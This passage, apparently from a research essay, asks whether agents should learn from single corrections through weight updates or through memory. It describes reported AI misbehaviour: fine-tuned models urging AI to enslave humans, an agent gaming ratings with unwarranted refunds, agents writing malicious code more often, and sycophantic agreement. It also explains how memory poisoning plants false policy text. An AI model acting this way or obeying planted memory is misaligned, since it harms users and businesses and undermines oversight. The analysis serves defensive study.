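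A few more cases can narrow this down if they differ in the right ways. If the reviewer refuses a second claim that shares only the amount and the missing receipt, four rules remain. If she then pays a $200 claim that has a receipt, the amount alone isn't enough for a refusal, and two rules remain. If she also pays a $20 claim without a receipt, only the rule with both conditions is left. Two of these four cases are ordinary payments, which most shops wouldn't think to record as feedback.

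Training on the single refusal makes the model more likely to refuse this claim and any others it processes similarly, but the operator can't control which of the 32 rules it learns. The operator could ask the reviewer for her reason and add it to the training example, but that sentence could go straight into memory without a weight update.

### How many reversals are enough?

The reviewer may also have been wrong, or right for a reason that doesn't apply to other cases, such as a reseller's contract. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how much one reversed payment should change the operator's mind.

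Before seeing any reversal, the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the shop has a general rule against paying claims like this one. If the rule exists, a reviewer will reverse such a payment with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, she will still reverse it with probability 0.15, because of a mistake or a local reason. By Bayes' rule, the chance $q$ that the rule exists after one reversal is

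$$q = \frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9 + 0.8\times 0.15} = \frac{0.18}{0.30} = 60\%.$$

Each independent reversal multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.15 = 6$. The odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 1.5 to 1 after one reversal (a probability of 60%), 9 to 1 after two (90%) and 54 to 1 after three (98%).

The result depends heavily on how often reviewers reverse payments when there is no general rule. If that probability is 0.3 instead of 0.15, each reversal only triples the odds that a general rule exists. The probability of a rule then rises to 43%, 69% and 87% over the first three reversals, and passes 95% only with the fourth. A shop that has never looked into why its reviewers reverse payments can't tell how much evidence one reversal provides.

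Whether $q$ is high enough depends on the stakes. Let $B$ be the benefit of the change if the rule exists and $H$ the harm if it doesn't. The change is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

$$qB > (1-q)H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If $H$ equals $B$, the operator needs a probability above 50%, and one reversal is enough. If $H$ is 19 times $B$, the operator needs a probability above 95%, which takes three reversals.

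The same evidence can therefore justify a memory entry but not a weight update. If an entry wrongly makes the agent ask for receipts, it will annoy some customers until someone deletes it, so its $H$ may be close to its $B$. A wrong lesson in the weights can affect every conversation and is much harder to find. With only one reversal as evidence, the shop should probably write the entry and leave the weights alone.

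This assumes that the reversals are independent. If the second reviewer read the first one's note and copied the reversal, hers adds no evidence. Partial copying also weakens the evidence. For example, each later reviewer might have a 50% chance of repeating the first reversal and otherwise judge for herself. A second reversal then has probability $0.5 + 0.5\times 0.9 = 0.95$ if the rule exists and $0.5 + 0.5\times 0.15 = 0.575$ if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.65 instead of 6.

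| Reversals | All independent | Later ones copied half the time | Later ones always copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 71% | 60% |
| 3 | 98% | 80% | 60% |

If copying happens half the time, the shop needs seven reversals to pass 95%. Three reversals by the same reviewer have a similar weakness, because one misunderstanding can cause all three.

A shared mistake is worse, since it sets a ceiling. Suppose that, if there is no such rule, there is a 5% chance that a mistaken memo has told every reviewer to reverse these payments. However many reversals come in, the probability of a real rule can't exceed

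$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\times 0.05} = 83\%.$$

To get past that, someone has to ask the person who sets the policy.

If a training set has only one example and that example is wrong, the whole set is wrong. If the shop trained on each reversal by itself with these odds, 40% of its updates would teach a rule that doesn't exist. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) gives some idea of how little error fine-tuning tolerates. GPT-4o's technical performance and safety both dropped sharply when 10% of the training data was incorrect.

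### What else the update changes

Training can make a model lose existing abilities, and it can spread a behaviour to situations where nobody taught it. The loss of abilities is closer to the shop's situation. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 1,000 facts, one after another. Each training step used a batch of paraphrases of a single fact, which is roughly how an operator would train on a single correction. The model's score on unrelated general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71% after training only an adapter.

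Lin and colleagues explain that training on a small amount of narrow data, such as a preference from one message, is especially likely to damage a model's general abilities. Their model had only 1.3 billion weights, and the damage came from a thousand updates. One update would do much less damage, but an operator who accepts one correction as enough for an update will have no obvious reason to refuse later ones, and could eventually make a thousand.

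Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answer contained a security hole and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none before fine-tuning. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

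Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as for a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that both the content of the examples and the intent behind them matter. A run of unexplained refusals might likewise teach a refund agent something about how to treat customers in general, but these experiments don't show that.

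Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 sets of bad training data and found no clear relation to size. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on prompts from outside the subject of the training. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate after, their score is

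$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

which is 0 for no change and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, it ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The models that trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near zero, so the bad answers caused the change, although with one training run per combination the exact ranking is uncertain.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. Training on insecure code only weakly triggered misalignment in the open models that Domingues and colleagues tested. Afterwards, the models' misalignment rate was 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used, but their discrimination score on the longer test had risen by 0.18, an increase that the eight questions did not detect.

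All these datasets contain hundreds or thousands of bad answers, most of which researchers wrote or generated for the purpose. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also tested incorrect answers that people had written naturally. These caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. An operator with honest reviewers therefore has more reason to worry about forgetting than about broad misalignment. The misalignment studies still matter here because they show that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to what will change.

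### Effects that ordinary tests miss

An operator might accept some side effects if tests could catch them before release. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how tests can miss them. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model looked fine on the standard questions. None of its answers was harmful when a user said "I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

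They found the same pattern with insecure code. When they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the instructions also asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. With that instruction, even 5% insecure code in the training data produced some misalignment.

The refund agent could have the same kind of fault. After training on the headphones claim, it might pass a hundred tests on shoes and books and still refuse headphones claims with valid receipts. The operator would find this only by testing claims similar to the training example, and one example doesn't show which similarities matter.

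More training may not remove the fault either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave their models up to 10,000 such examples, and the models again did well on the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the code training. The two results are compatible if the harmless examples taught the models when to behave well but left the misaligned behavior in place for other prompts.

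Stopping training early might help, but here too the evidence conflicts. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the weights every few steps. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found an earlier version with at least 90% of the coding skill and no statistically significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues had studied a different model, which kept improving at the task after misalignment began, and they doubted that early stopping would work. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules and found none that clearly gave better behaviour for the same amount of learning. Even if early stopping works, the operator has to test every saved version for misbehaviour on unrelated questions to know when to stop, which is a lot of testing for one refund claim.

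The effect of a particular example is also hard to predict. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad training examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which fifth the researchers removed. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on questions before training to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterward, but a shop can't yet rely on such methods.

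A lesson stored as text is easier to inspect and remove than one trained into the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about agents that keep learning after release, points out that people can read what an agent has stored as text, filter it, and remove it if the agent drifts too far from the version they tested. An operator who catches a bad weight update soon afterwards can reload the old weights, but after forty more updates they would also have to repeat those forty without the bad one.

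### What the cheaper destination is worth

Only one of the five explanations for the original $180 reversal, a misread receipt, would be a reason to change the weights, and one misreading doesn't show that the model misreads receipts often. So even an operator who knew the true explanation would not train on this one case.

A cheaper destination also changes the decision condition, because $B$ should count only what the weight update adds. Suppose a working receipt rule is worth $1,000 a year to the shop, and a wrong update would do $1,000 of damage. If training were the only option, the operator would need $q$ above 50%, and one reversal would do. If a memory entry already delivers $900 of the benefit, training adds only $100, and the required probability rises to

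$$\frac{1000}{100+1000} = 91\%.$$

Two independent reversals now fall just short, at 90%. This kind of assumption isn't far-fetched, since stored corrections produced large gains in the banking tests, although those gains depended on the agent finding and following the correction.

By the same condition, one demonstration can be enough when $H$ is small. A programmer who runs a small model on her own laptop, keeps a copy of the old weights and is the only user has very little to lose by trying the update.

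### Learning mathematics from one problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict this section's argument. Training a small mathematics model on a single geometry problem raised its score on a test of 500 other problems from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on about 1,200 problems.

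Wang and colleagues looked more closely at another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, which worked about as well for training. The last step is finding the cube root of 2,048. The model could already do almost all of the problem. Before training, 57.8% of its attempts ended in 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, though the answer key gave 12.8. In each training step, the model made 1,024 attempts at the problem, and a program rewarded those that matched the key. The model began to produce gibberish on the training problem only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, and even then it still did well on the test.

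So the single example supplied very little information. The training made the model use abilities it already had, and some of the gain came from putting answers in the right format. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained the model only to vary its output more, the score still reached 63.4%. A general-purpose model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved much less, from 40.8% to 45.8%.

A shop's policy is a different kind of thing to learn. No amount of practice on the headphones claim will bring out a $150 limit that the model has never seen. There is also no answer key, except for the reviewer's decision, which is the very thing in doubt. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the key is wrong:

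| Answer the program rewarded | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the original key | 74.8% |
| 12.7, more accurate | 73.4% |
| 929725, wrong, and the model never guesses it | 64.4% |
| 4, wrong, but the model sometimes guesses it | 57.0% |

A wrong answer did the most damage when the model could learn to give it. A refund agent can always learn to give the wrong answer because it has only a few options, such as pay, refuse or ask.

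Almost every problem the team tried raised the score by about 30 points or more, except one with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), got better results in physics, chemistry and biology from a problem the researchers designed to combine several skills. An operator can't choose or design its examples this way, because it gets whatever corrections customers and reviewers happen to make.

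The experiment also shows that training on one example can change a model's behaviour far outside the example's subject. Training on the geometry problem raised the model's algebra score from 37.1% to 89.5%, and its score on a set of science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%. These side effects were good, but nothing guarantees that they will be when the example is a disputed refund.

### Changing only a few weights

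Other researchers try to limit the side effects by changing fewer weights. One approach, model editing, calculates a small change that makes the model give a new answer to one question, such as who runs a certain company. A good edit should also work when the user rephrases the question, and leave other answers alone. Some editing methods add a simple term to one of the tables of weights, $W$. If $x$ is the model's internal representation of the input, the edited table produces

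$$(W + uv^{\top})x = Wx + (v^{\top}x)\,u.$$

The vector $u$ is the change in output, and $v$ determines which inputs receive it. An input for which $v^{\top}x = 0$ isn't affected. But a claim for headphones and a question about headphones will have similar representations, so $v^{\top}x$ is unlikely to be zero for exactly the inputs the operator wants to leave unaffected. Editing can change a fact in the model using a single statement of it, so learning doesn't always take many examples. Editing doesn't check whether the statement is true, though, and it suits facts better than policies about when to act, such as the receipt rule.

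An adapter adds several terms of the same kind to many tables, and ordinary training finds their values. The one real advantage of adapters is that the operator can detach them. A shop could keep one for refunds only, or one per client, so that a bad lesson never reached anyone else. This partly answers the worry about undoing a change. But being detachable doesn't keep the change within a topic, as the 71% loss in the experiment by Lin and colleagues shows. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an adapter with a single term was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

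The best answer to the worry about side effects is the method that Lin and colleagues propose, sparse memory fine-tuning. They replace one layer of the model with a table of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. Despite the name, this "memory" is part of the weights, and nobody can read it like a note. For each batch of training data, the method gives every slot $i$ a score,

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1},$$

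where $c(i)$ is how often the batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (here $B$ is that sample, not the benefit), and $n_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. It then trains only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the uses in the batch but appears in all 1,000 batches of ordinary text. Its score is $0.05\times\ln(1001/1001) = 0$, so training leaves the slot unchanged. Another slot accounts for 2% of the uses but appears in 9 of the 1,000 batches. Its score is $0.02\times\ln(1001/10) = 0.09$, which makes it a good candidate for training because changing it should disturb little else.

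This method lowered the score on unrelated questions by 11%, compared with 89% and 71% for the usual methods, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The original version needs a model built with such a layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the layers to existing models and also reports minimal forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged the models' reasoning.

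Sparse training is a strong answer to the problem of forgetting, at least for facts, which are all that Lin and colleagues tested. An operator could also save the old values of the 500 slots and restore them later, as long as no other update had changed them since. But sparse training doesn't change the probability that the lesson is right, which is still 60%. If the reviewer opened the wrong order, the model will store her mistake.

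### Skills that don't fit in a note

There is still a serious case for training the weights, because some skills are hard to put into words. An experienced reviewer can often spot a forged receipt at a glance, from the spacing of the digits or a logo that is slightly off, but she couldn't write down everything she looks for. Trying might produce a forty-page guide with nested exceptions, and language models seem to perform poorly when a prompt contains that much interrelated detail. People learn to drive by practising until most of it needs no thought, rather than by rereading notes before each journey, and training is the closest thing a language model has to that practice.

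If this is right, an agent that learns only through text will stay a beginner at some parts of the job, however good its notes are. The misread receipts are probably an example. The agent can store a memory entry about looking carefully at the decimal point, but the entry won't help if the model can't make out the point in a blurred photograph.

This is a good argument for training on accumulated feedback, but it barely supports training on one example. A single example is least informative when a skill is hard to describe, because nobody can state the rule that the example leaves out. The reviewer learned to recognise forgeries from hundreds of receipts. Cursor, which updates its agent's weights from live use, needs large batches to get a usable signal.

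Accumulated feedback also weakens most of the premises. Varied cases rule out wrong rules, and independent mistakes partly cancel out. The operator can keep some examples out of training and use them to test whether the model learned anything more general, which is impossible with only one example. Combining forty corrections into one update also requires one round of tests instead of forty.

For the refund agent, this could mean saving every misread receipt with the amount a person confirmed. Once the shop has 500, it could train on 400 of them, mixed with receipts the agent already reads correctly. It would then test the new weights on the remaining 100, on different receipts that the old weights read correctly, and on tasks such as answering questions about deliveries. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also suggests adding a small amount of training on the character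 developers want the model to have before they release each update. Until it has 500 misread receipts, the shop can have a person read any receipt the agent finds unclear.

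## How honest but wrong feedback spreads through memory

An operator can easily delete a wrong lesson from memory, but someone first has to notice that it is wrong. This can take a long time, because an agent that follows the lesson leaves records that seem to support it. One honest mistake by a reviewer is enough to cause this, even if nobody attacks the agent.

### A refund note that confirms itself

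A customer returns a pair of opened headphones, and the refund agent pays her $180. A reviewer wants to check the payment but opens the wrong order, for earplugs, which the shop never takes back once opened. She reverses the refund and comments, "we don't refund these if they've been opened." The agent is working from the headphones order, so it stores this entry:

> WHEN a customer claims a refund for opened headphones, THEN refuse.

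The shop does refund opened headphones. A week later another customer wants to return a pair, and the agent searches its memory, finds the mistaken entry and refuses. She replies "OK, thanks anyway" and leaves. Reviewers mostly look at payments, and the agent made none, so nobody checks the case. When the session ends, the system prompts the agent to record what it learned. The customer was polite and nobody reversed the refusal, so the agent writes a second entry saying that customers accept this policy, and the next search returns two entries that agree.

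The second entry adds no evidence, because an agent that has read the first one refuses the claim whether or not the shop has such a rule. After fifty refusals, the agent's memory could contain fifty confirmations that all come from one wrong click.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction and write it as a chain:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \longrightarrow e_j \longrightarrow H \longrightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}.$$

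During a task, the old rule $s_{\text{parent}}$ is in the prompt and influences what the agent does, $e_j$. The record of that task joins the collection $H$, from which the agent later derives a new rule, $s_{\text{candidate}}$. If the old rule contains an error, the new one can contain it too. If the operator deletes the old rule, the record and the new rule remain.

To look for such chains, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six test settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove the errors were inherited. Difficult tasks might repeatedly retrieve the same rules and also produce poor new ones.

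They also ran a more direct experiment, in which agents wrote guidance for each task and then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks. On simulated household tasks, discarding the guidance instead of storing it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% with Llama-4-Scout, and from 92.7% to 96.0% with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next. On simulated shopping, it raised the rate from 34.0% to 46.3% with Llama-4-Scout and from 47.3% to 54.0% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Storing the guidance therefore lowered success rates, though some of the drop may have come from guidance that was right for one task and wrong for the next.

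Correct information in the prompt doesn't always override a false memory. *Honest Lying* (2026) studied agents that write a diagnosis after each failed attempt and read it before the next. Some stored confident but false accounts of the task and kept acting on them, even though the environment restated the real task at every new attempt. When agents grade their own work, a wrong solution can also get a good grade and look like a success worth reusing, as *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

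### Five faults in stored lessons

The headphones entry is simply false. Other entries do harm even though they started from something true.

| Fault | Entry in memory | What is true | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lesson | "Refuse refunds for opened headphones" | The shop refunds them | Refuses valid claims |
| True lesson applied too widely | "Ask for an itemised receipt" | This holds only above $150 | Bothers customers with $20 claims |
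| Outdated lesson | "Ask for a receipt above $150" | The limit rose to $200 in May | Asks for receipts on $180 claims |
| Two lessons in conflict | "Pay if the courier confirms a loss" and "never pay without a receipt" | The courier's confirmation is enough | Pays or refuses depending on which entry it finds |
| Lesson distorted by summarising | "The receipt limit is $200" | A manager said it might rise to $200 next year | Pays $180 claims without a receipt |

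The false lesson is the only one the operator should delete entirely. Deleting any of the others would also remove information the shop needs, such as the fact that large claims require a receipt.

The way a system asks for lessons can produce false ones. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites research in which systems proposed safeguards against failures that had never happened, partly because their instructions presupposed a failure. An agent that has to explain "what went wrong" every time a reviewer reverses its decision will produce an explanation even when the reviewer was mistaken because they had opened the wrong order.

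The experiments on coding permissions and changing household preferences showed that overly broad or outdated lessons can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. Conflicts between entries are harder to spot because each entry may look reasonable on its own. They also make the agent's behaviour erratic. Two customers with the same lost-parcel problem can get different answers because the search returned different entries for their differently worded messages.

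### Agents copy what they retrieve

All five faults matter more because agents follow their memories closely. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store complete past runs and retrieve similar ones as examples. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, whether or not the old output was right.

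They then varied which runs the agents stored. Each agent attempted between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, and the table shows the percentage it got right.

| Runs added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a fixed set of starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the known right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

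The agent did worse when it stored every run than when it stored no new ones. With hospital records, it was wrong so often that nearly seven in eight of the runs it added must have been faulty.

Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the errors compound for the driving agent. They repeated each test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored path with the correct one. The gap between the real and the corrected memory grew as runs accumulated when the agent stored every run, or every run that the language model approved, but closed when it stored only runs close to the right answer. In a separate test, the agent stored nothing new, but errors in the starting examples made performance drop quickly within 500 tasks.

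In the strict condition, a program stood in for a careful human reviewer by comparing each result with the answer key, whereas a real reviewer would sometimes be wrong. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but the main pattern also held for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in the driving task.

Xiong and colleagues also rearranged the tasks so that similar ones arrived together and the mix changed abruptly twice. Agents that kept only verified runs did about as well as before. This is mildly reassuring about old records. But the right answer to each task never changed, so the test doesn't cover cases like a shop raising its receipt limit.

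### One rewarded refund

Copying is especially risky when the feedback measures something other than what the operator wants. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent over 100 conversations and tested it on the same ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it began giving refunds it shouldn't have. According to the logs, it had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

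This is one run with ten test requests, so it shows that a single episode can change an agent's behaviour but not how often this happens. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory contained past actions that had earned good feedback but would harm the user or the business if repeated in the new case. In the medical example, reassuring people had earned the agent good feedback, so it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven leading models of the time made the harmful choice in 71.8% of cases on average, and never made it without the memory. The researchers built the cases to mislead, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

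Memories that have nothing to do with safety can also weaken an agent's caution. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and writing down strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Strategies for completing tasks may encourage the agent to complete even those it should refuse. But the comparison was with an empty memory, so any long text about coding might have had some of the same effect.

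Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered harmful choices in the 40 cases to 51.4%. Agents therefore seem to rely on memory more than they need to, and the instruction only partly corrects this.

### Summaries that lose the lesson

Systems that keep their memory short often ask a model to rewrite all of it after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a rewrite harmed an agent that worked with simulated apps such as email and file storage. After 60 steps, the agent's memory was 18,282 tokens long and it completed 66.7% of its tasks. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and the success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached with no memory.

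That was a single case, and most losses are probably more gradual. Suppose each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping the words "above $150" in the receipt rule. After 20 rewrites, the chance that they remain is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites, because a mistake in one summary also influences what the system retrieves when it writes the next. A system that keeps the original records can recover the missing words from them.

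Rewriting a memory can also add false claims. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman's plan to found an academy became a memory that she was already building it. In that study, such changes, from planned to done or from one date to another, became more common with each round of rewriting. When three models received a distorted memory in place of a correct one, failures rose by 84 to 93 percentage points, nearly as much as when a memory required by the question was removed. The models evidently had little else to go on, so these figures measure how much they depended on the memory, not how often memories become distorted. According to *KEEPER* (2026), an incorrect claim often survives further rewriting, so a summary can lose a true detail and keep a false one.

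*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) shows that updating an agent's lessons can do harm, although many memory systems update them after every task on the assumption that an update is at worst harmless. Agents often benefited from individual past cases but didn't reliably turn them into lessons that stayed useful over a long run. On a stream of abstract puzzles, agents that could keep, delete or summarise past cases mostly kept them, and did better than agents that had to summarise.

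### How readily models accept stored feedback

Stored comments change some models' answers more than others'. Megagon Labs' *Memory-Augmented Learning for LLM Agents Without Fine-Tuning* describes tests of six models, including GPT-5, on medical questions, reasoning problems and predictions of people's preferences. The system wrote critiques of earlier answers with access to the correct answers, then gave these critiques to the models. The best method raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points compared with using no memory.

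The team measured how receptive each model was to outside reasoning, which it calls suggestibility. More suggestible models tended to gain more from the critiques, with a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match. The accompanying paper, *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), describes a model with low suggestibility (56.2%) that benefited little from any guidance. An operator therefore can't just choose a less suggestible model to resist wrong feedback, because it would also ignore good corrections. Megagon Labs warns that more suggestible models may be easier to attack.

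The models were also more receptive to critiques attributed to the user than to those attributed to themselves or another model. A refund agent should often give the user's critiques less weight than the others, because a customer who writes "your policy covers accidental damage" has no authority over the policy and has something to gain.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls the next step persistent sycophancy. The agent accepts the customer's claim and saves it to memory. In a later conversation, it relies on the note without seeing where it came from. The entry "policy covers accidental damage" looks the same whether a manager or a customer supplied it.

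*Recalling Too Well* (2026) provides some evidence that memory makes models more sycophantic in general. OpenAI had no such evidence when it explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. The paper simulated conversations in which users expressed misconceptions, then tested five models with three memory systems. The models agreed with the misconceptions more often when they used a memory system than when they read the old conversations in full. Extracting memories from the conversations accounted for a substantial part of the increase, perhaps because this step keeps the user's claim and drops the objections to it.

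Memories about the user can have this effect too. *PersistBench* (2026) includes tests that pair objective questions with memories of a user's strong beliefs, self-image or claims of expertise. Even a true note that a customer "is an electronics engineer" might lead the refund agent to accept her account of why the headphones failed, although her profession doesn't justify a refund.

### Why some stores help

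Memory can still improve an agent's performance. Stored corrections produced large gains in the banking experiment, and even the designs that Wang and colleagues criticise did better on average than a plain agent. Across nine combinations of model and task, the plain agent succeeded about 41% of the time, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored rules, 53.5% for agents that stored records of past runs, and 59.9% for agents that wrote temporary guidance from those records.

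How reliably the system can tell good runs from bad ones seems to matter most. Zhang and colleagues built a memory of separate entries, each with counts of how often it had helped or misled the agent, and changed only the entries that a new task affected. On the simulated apps, where the agent can see whether its code ran, this raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.5% without access to the right answers. On labelling items in financial reports, where no such signal exists, the method raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the system could see the right answers but lowered it to 67.3% when it couldn't. With the newer GPT-5.1, accuracy rose slightly even without the answers, from 73.5% to 75.2%, while an older method that rewrites its whole memory still lowered it to 70.0%.

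The same is true of deleting entries. Xiong and colleagues removed runs that had led to poor results when agents reused them. When they used the answer key to judge the results, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When they used a language model instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model sometimes threw out useful runs.

A memory store can still help when it contains errors, though. In the hospital-records test, more than half of the runs that the language model approved must have been wrong, yet accuracy was almost twice as high as with the fixed examples. Zhang and colleagues also planted harmful advice in the financial labelling task. The agent scored 78.3% with clean memory and 76.1% with bad advice at every fifth step. It fell below its no-memory score of 70.7% only when the bad advice came at every step. But the rest of the advice in that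 test came from tasks with known answers, so it could outweigh the bad items. In the headphones case, the later entries agree with the mistake, so they can't outweigh it.

The work on rewriting suggests that keeping original cases also helps. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* likewise found that critiques of particular cases generally worked better than general guidance drawn from them. Even a rule that has been checked may be worse than the records it was drawn from. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check each new rule before storing it, an agent that relied on stored rules improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on simulated shopping. But adding the approved rules to the agent that wrote temporary guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

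Finally, an agent can correct a wrong lesson if it keeps meeting evidence against it. In one case from *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent in a simulated house ran out of steps while looking for an apple and a potato. It found both kinds of object in later runs, and the earlier failures were then attributed in memory to the number of steps searching takes. This correction was possible because the agent kept searching and could see when it succeeded. The refund agent stops refunding opened headphones, so it never sees how the shop would have responded to another refund. The shop will probably discover the mistake only when a refused customer complains to someone other than the agent.

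## How planted feedback corrupts memory and weights

One wrong click put the entry about opened headphones into the refund agent's memory. A customer could try to plant an entry on purpose, such as one saying that the shop refunds accidental damage, to get money the shop doesn't owe her. Memory poisoning means deliberately causing an agent to store false or harmful text that steers it later. Attackers can also target the weights by casting false votes on a model's answers and waiting for the provider to train on them.

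Three other attacks are easy to confuse with memory poisoning:

- Prompt injection hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The instructions stop working when the session ends, so the attacker has to get them into the prompt every time. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write.
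- A poisoned reference document is a false text in a collection that the agent searches but doesn't write, such as a doctored copy of the refund policy. The attacker has to get the document into the collection, whereas in memory poisoning the agent does the storing.
- Poisoned training data changes the weights rather than the memory. Planted votes do their damage this way.

### How a stranger's text comes to look like shop policy

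Suppose a customer attaches a letter to her claim that wrongly says the shop covers accidental damage. The agent has to read the letter to handle the claim. When the session ends, it saves the false policy to memory without recording that it came from a customer's letter. A month later, someone else claims for a dropped pair of headphones. The agent searches its memory, finds the false policy among the shop's real rules, and pays the claim.

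As in persistent sycophancy, the stored entry doesn't show who made the claim. Dash and colleagues note that models can't reliably tell sources apart when a prompt contains several texts, so the model may fail to identify the letter's source even while the letter is still in the prompt.

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which outside text can reach memory:

- The text asks the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys as if its user had asked.
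- The system prompt tells the agent to save anything useful, and a false statement looks useful.
- The agent summarises a long conversation to save space, and the summary keeps what seems important regardless of who said it.
- The agent turns a finished task into a written skill, and a planted step becomes part of it.

Only the first channel requires planted text that looks like a command; in the others, it can look like an ordinary statement of fact. The last channel is more dangerous in agents that revise their own skills, because every run that finishes without an error counts as evidence that the procedure works, so later revisions build on the planted step. The headphones entry gained false support in much the same way, though no attacker was involved.

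Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, split an attack into three stages, and its overall chance of success is

$$P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{stored})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

Published success rates can refer to any one of these factors, or to the whole product.

### Two agents with the same model

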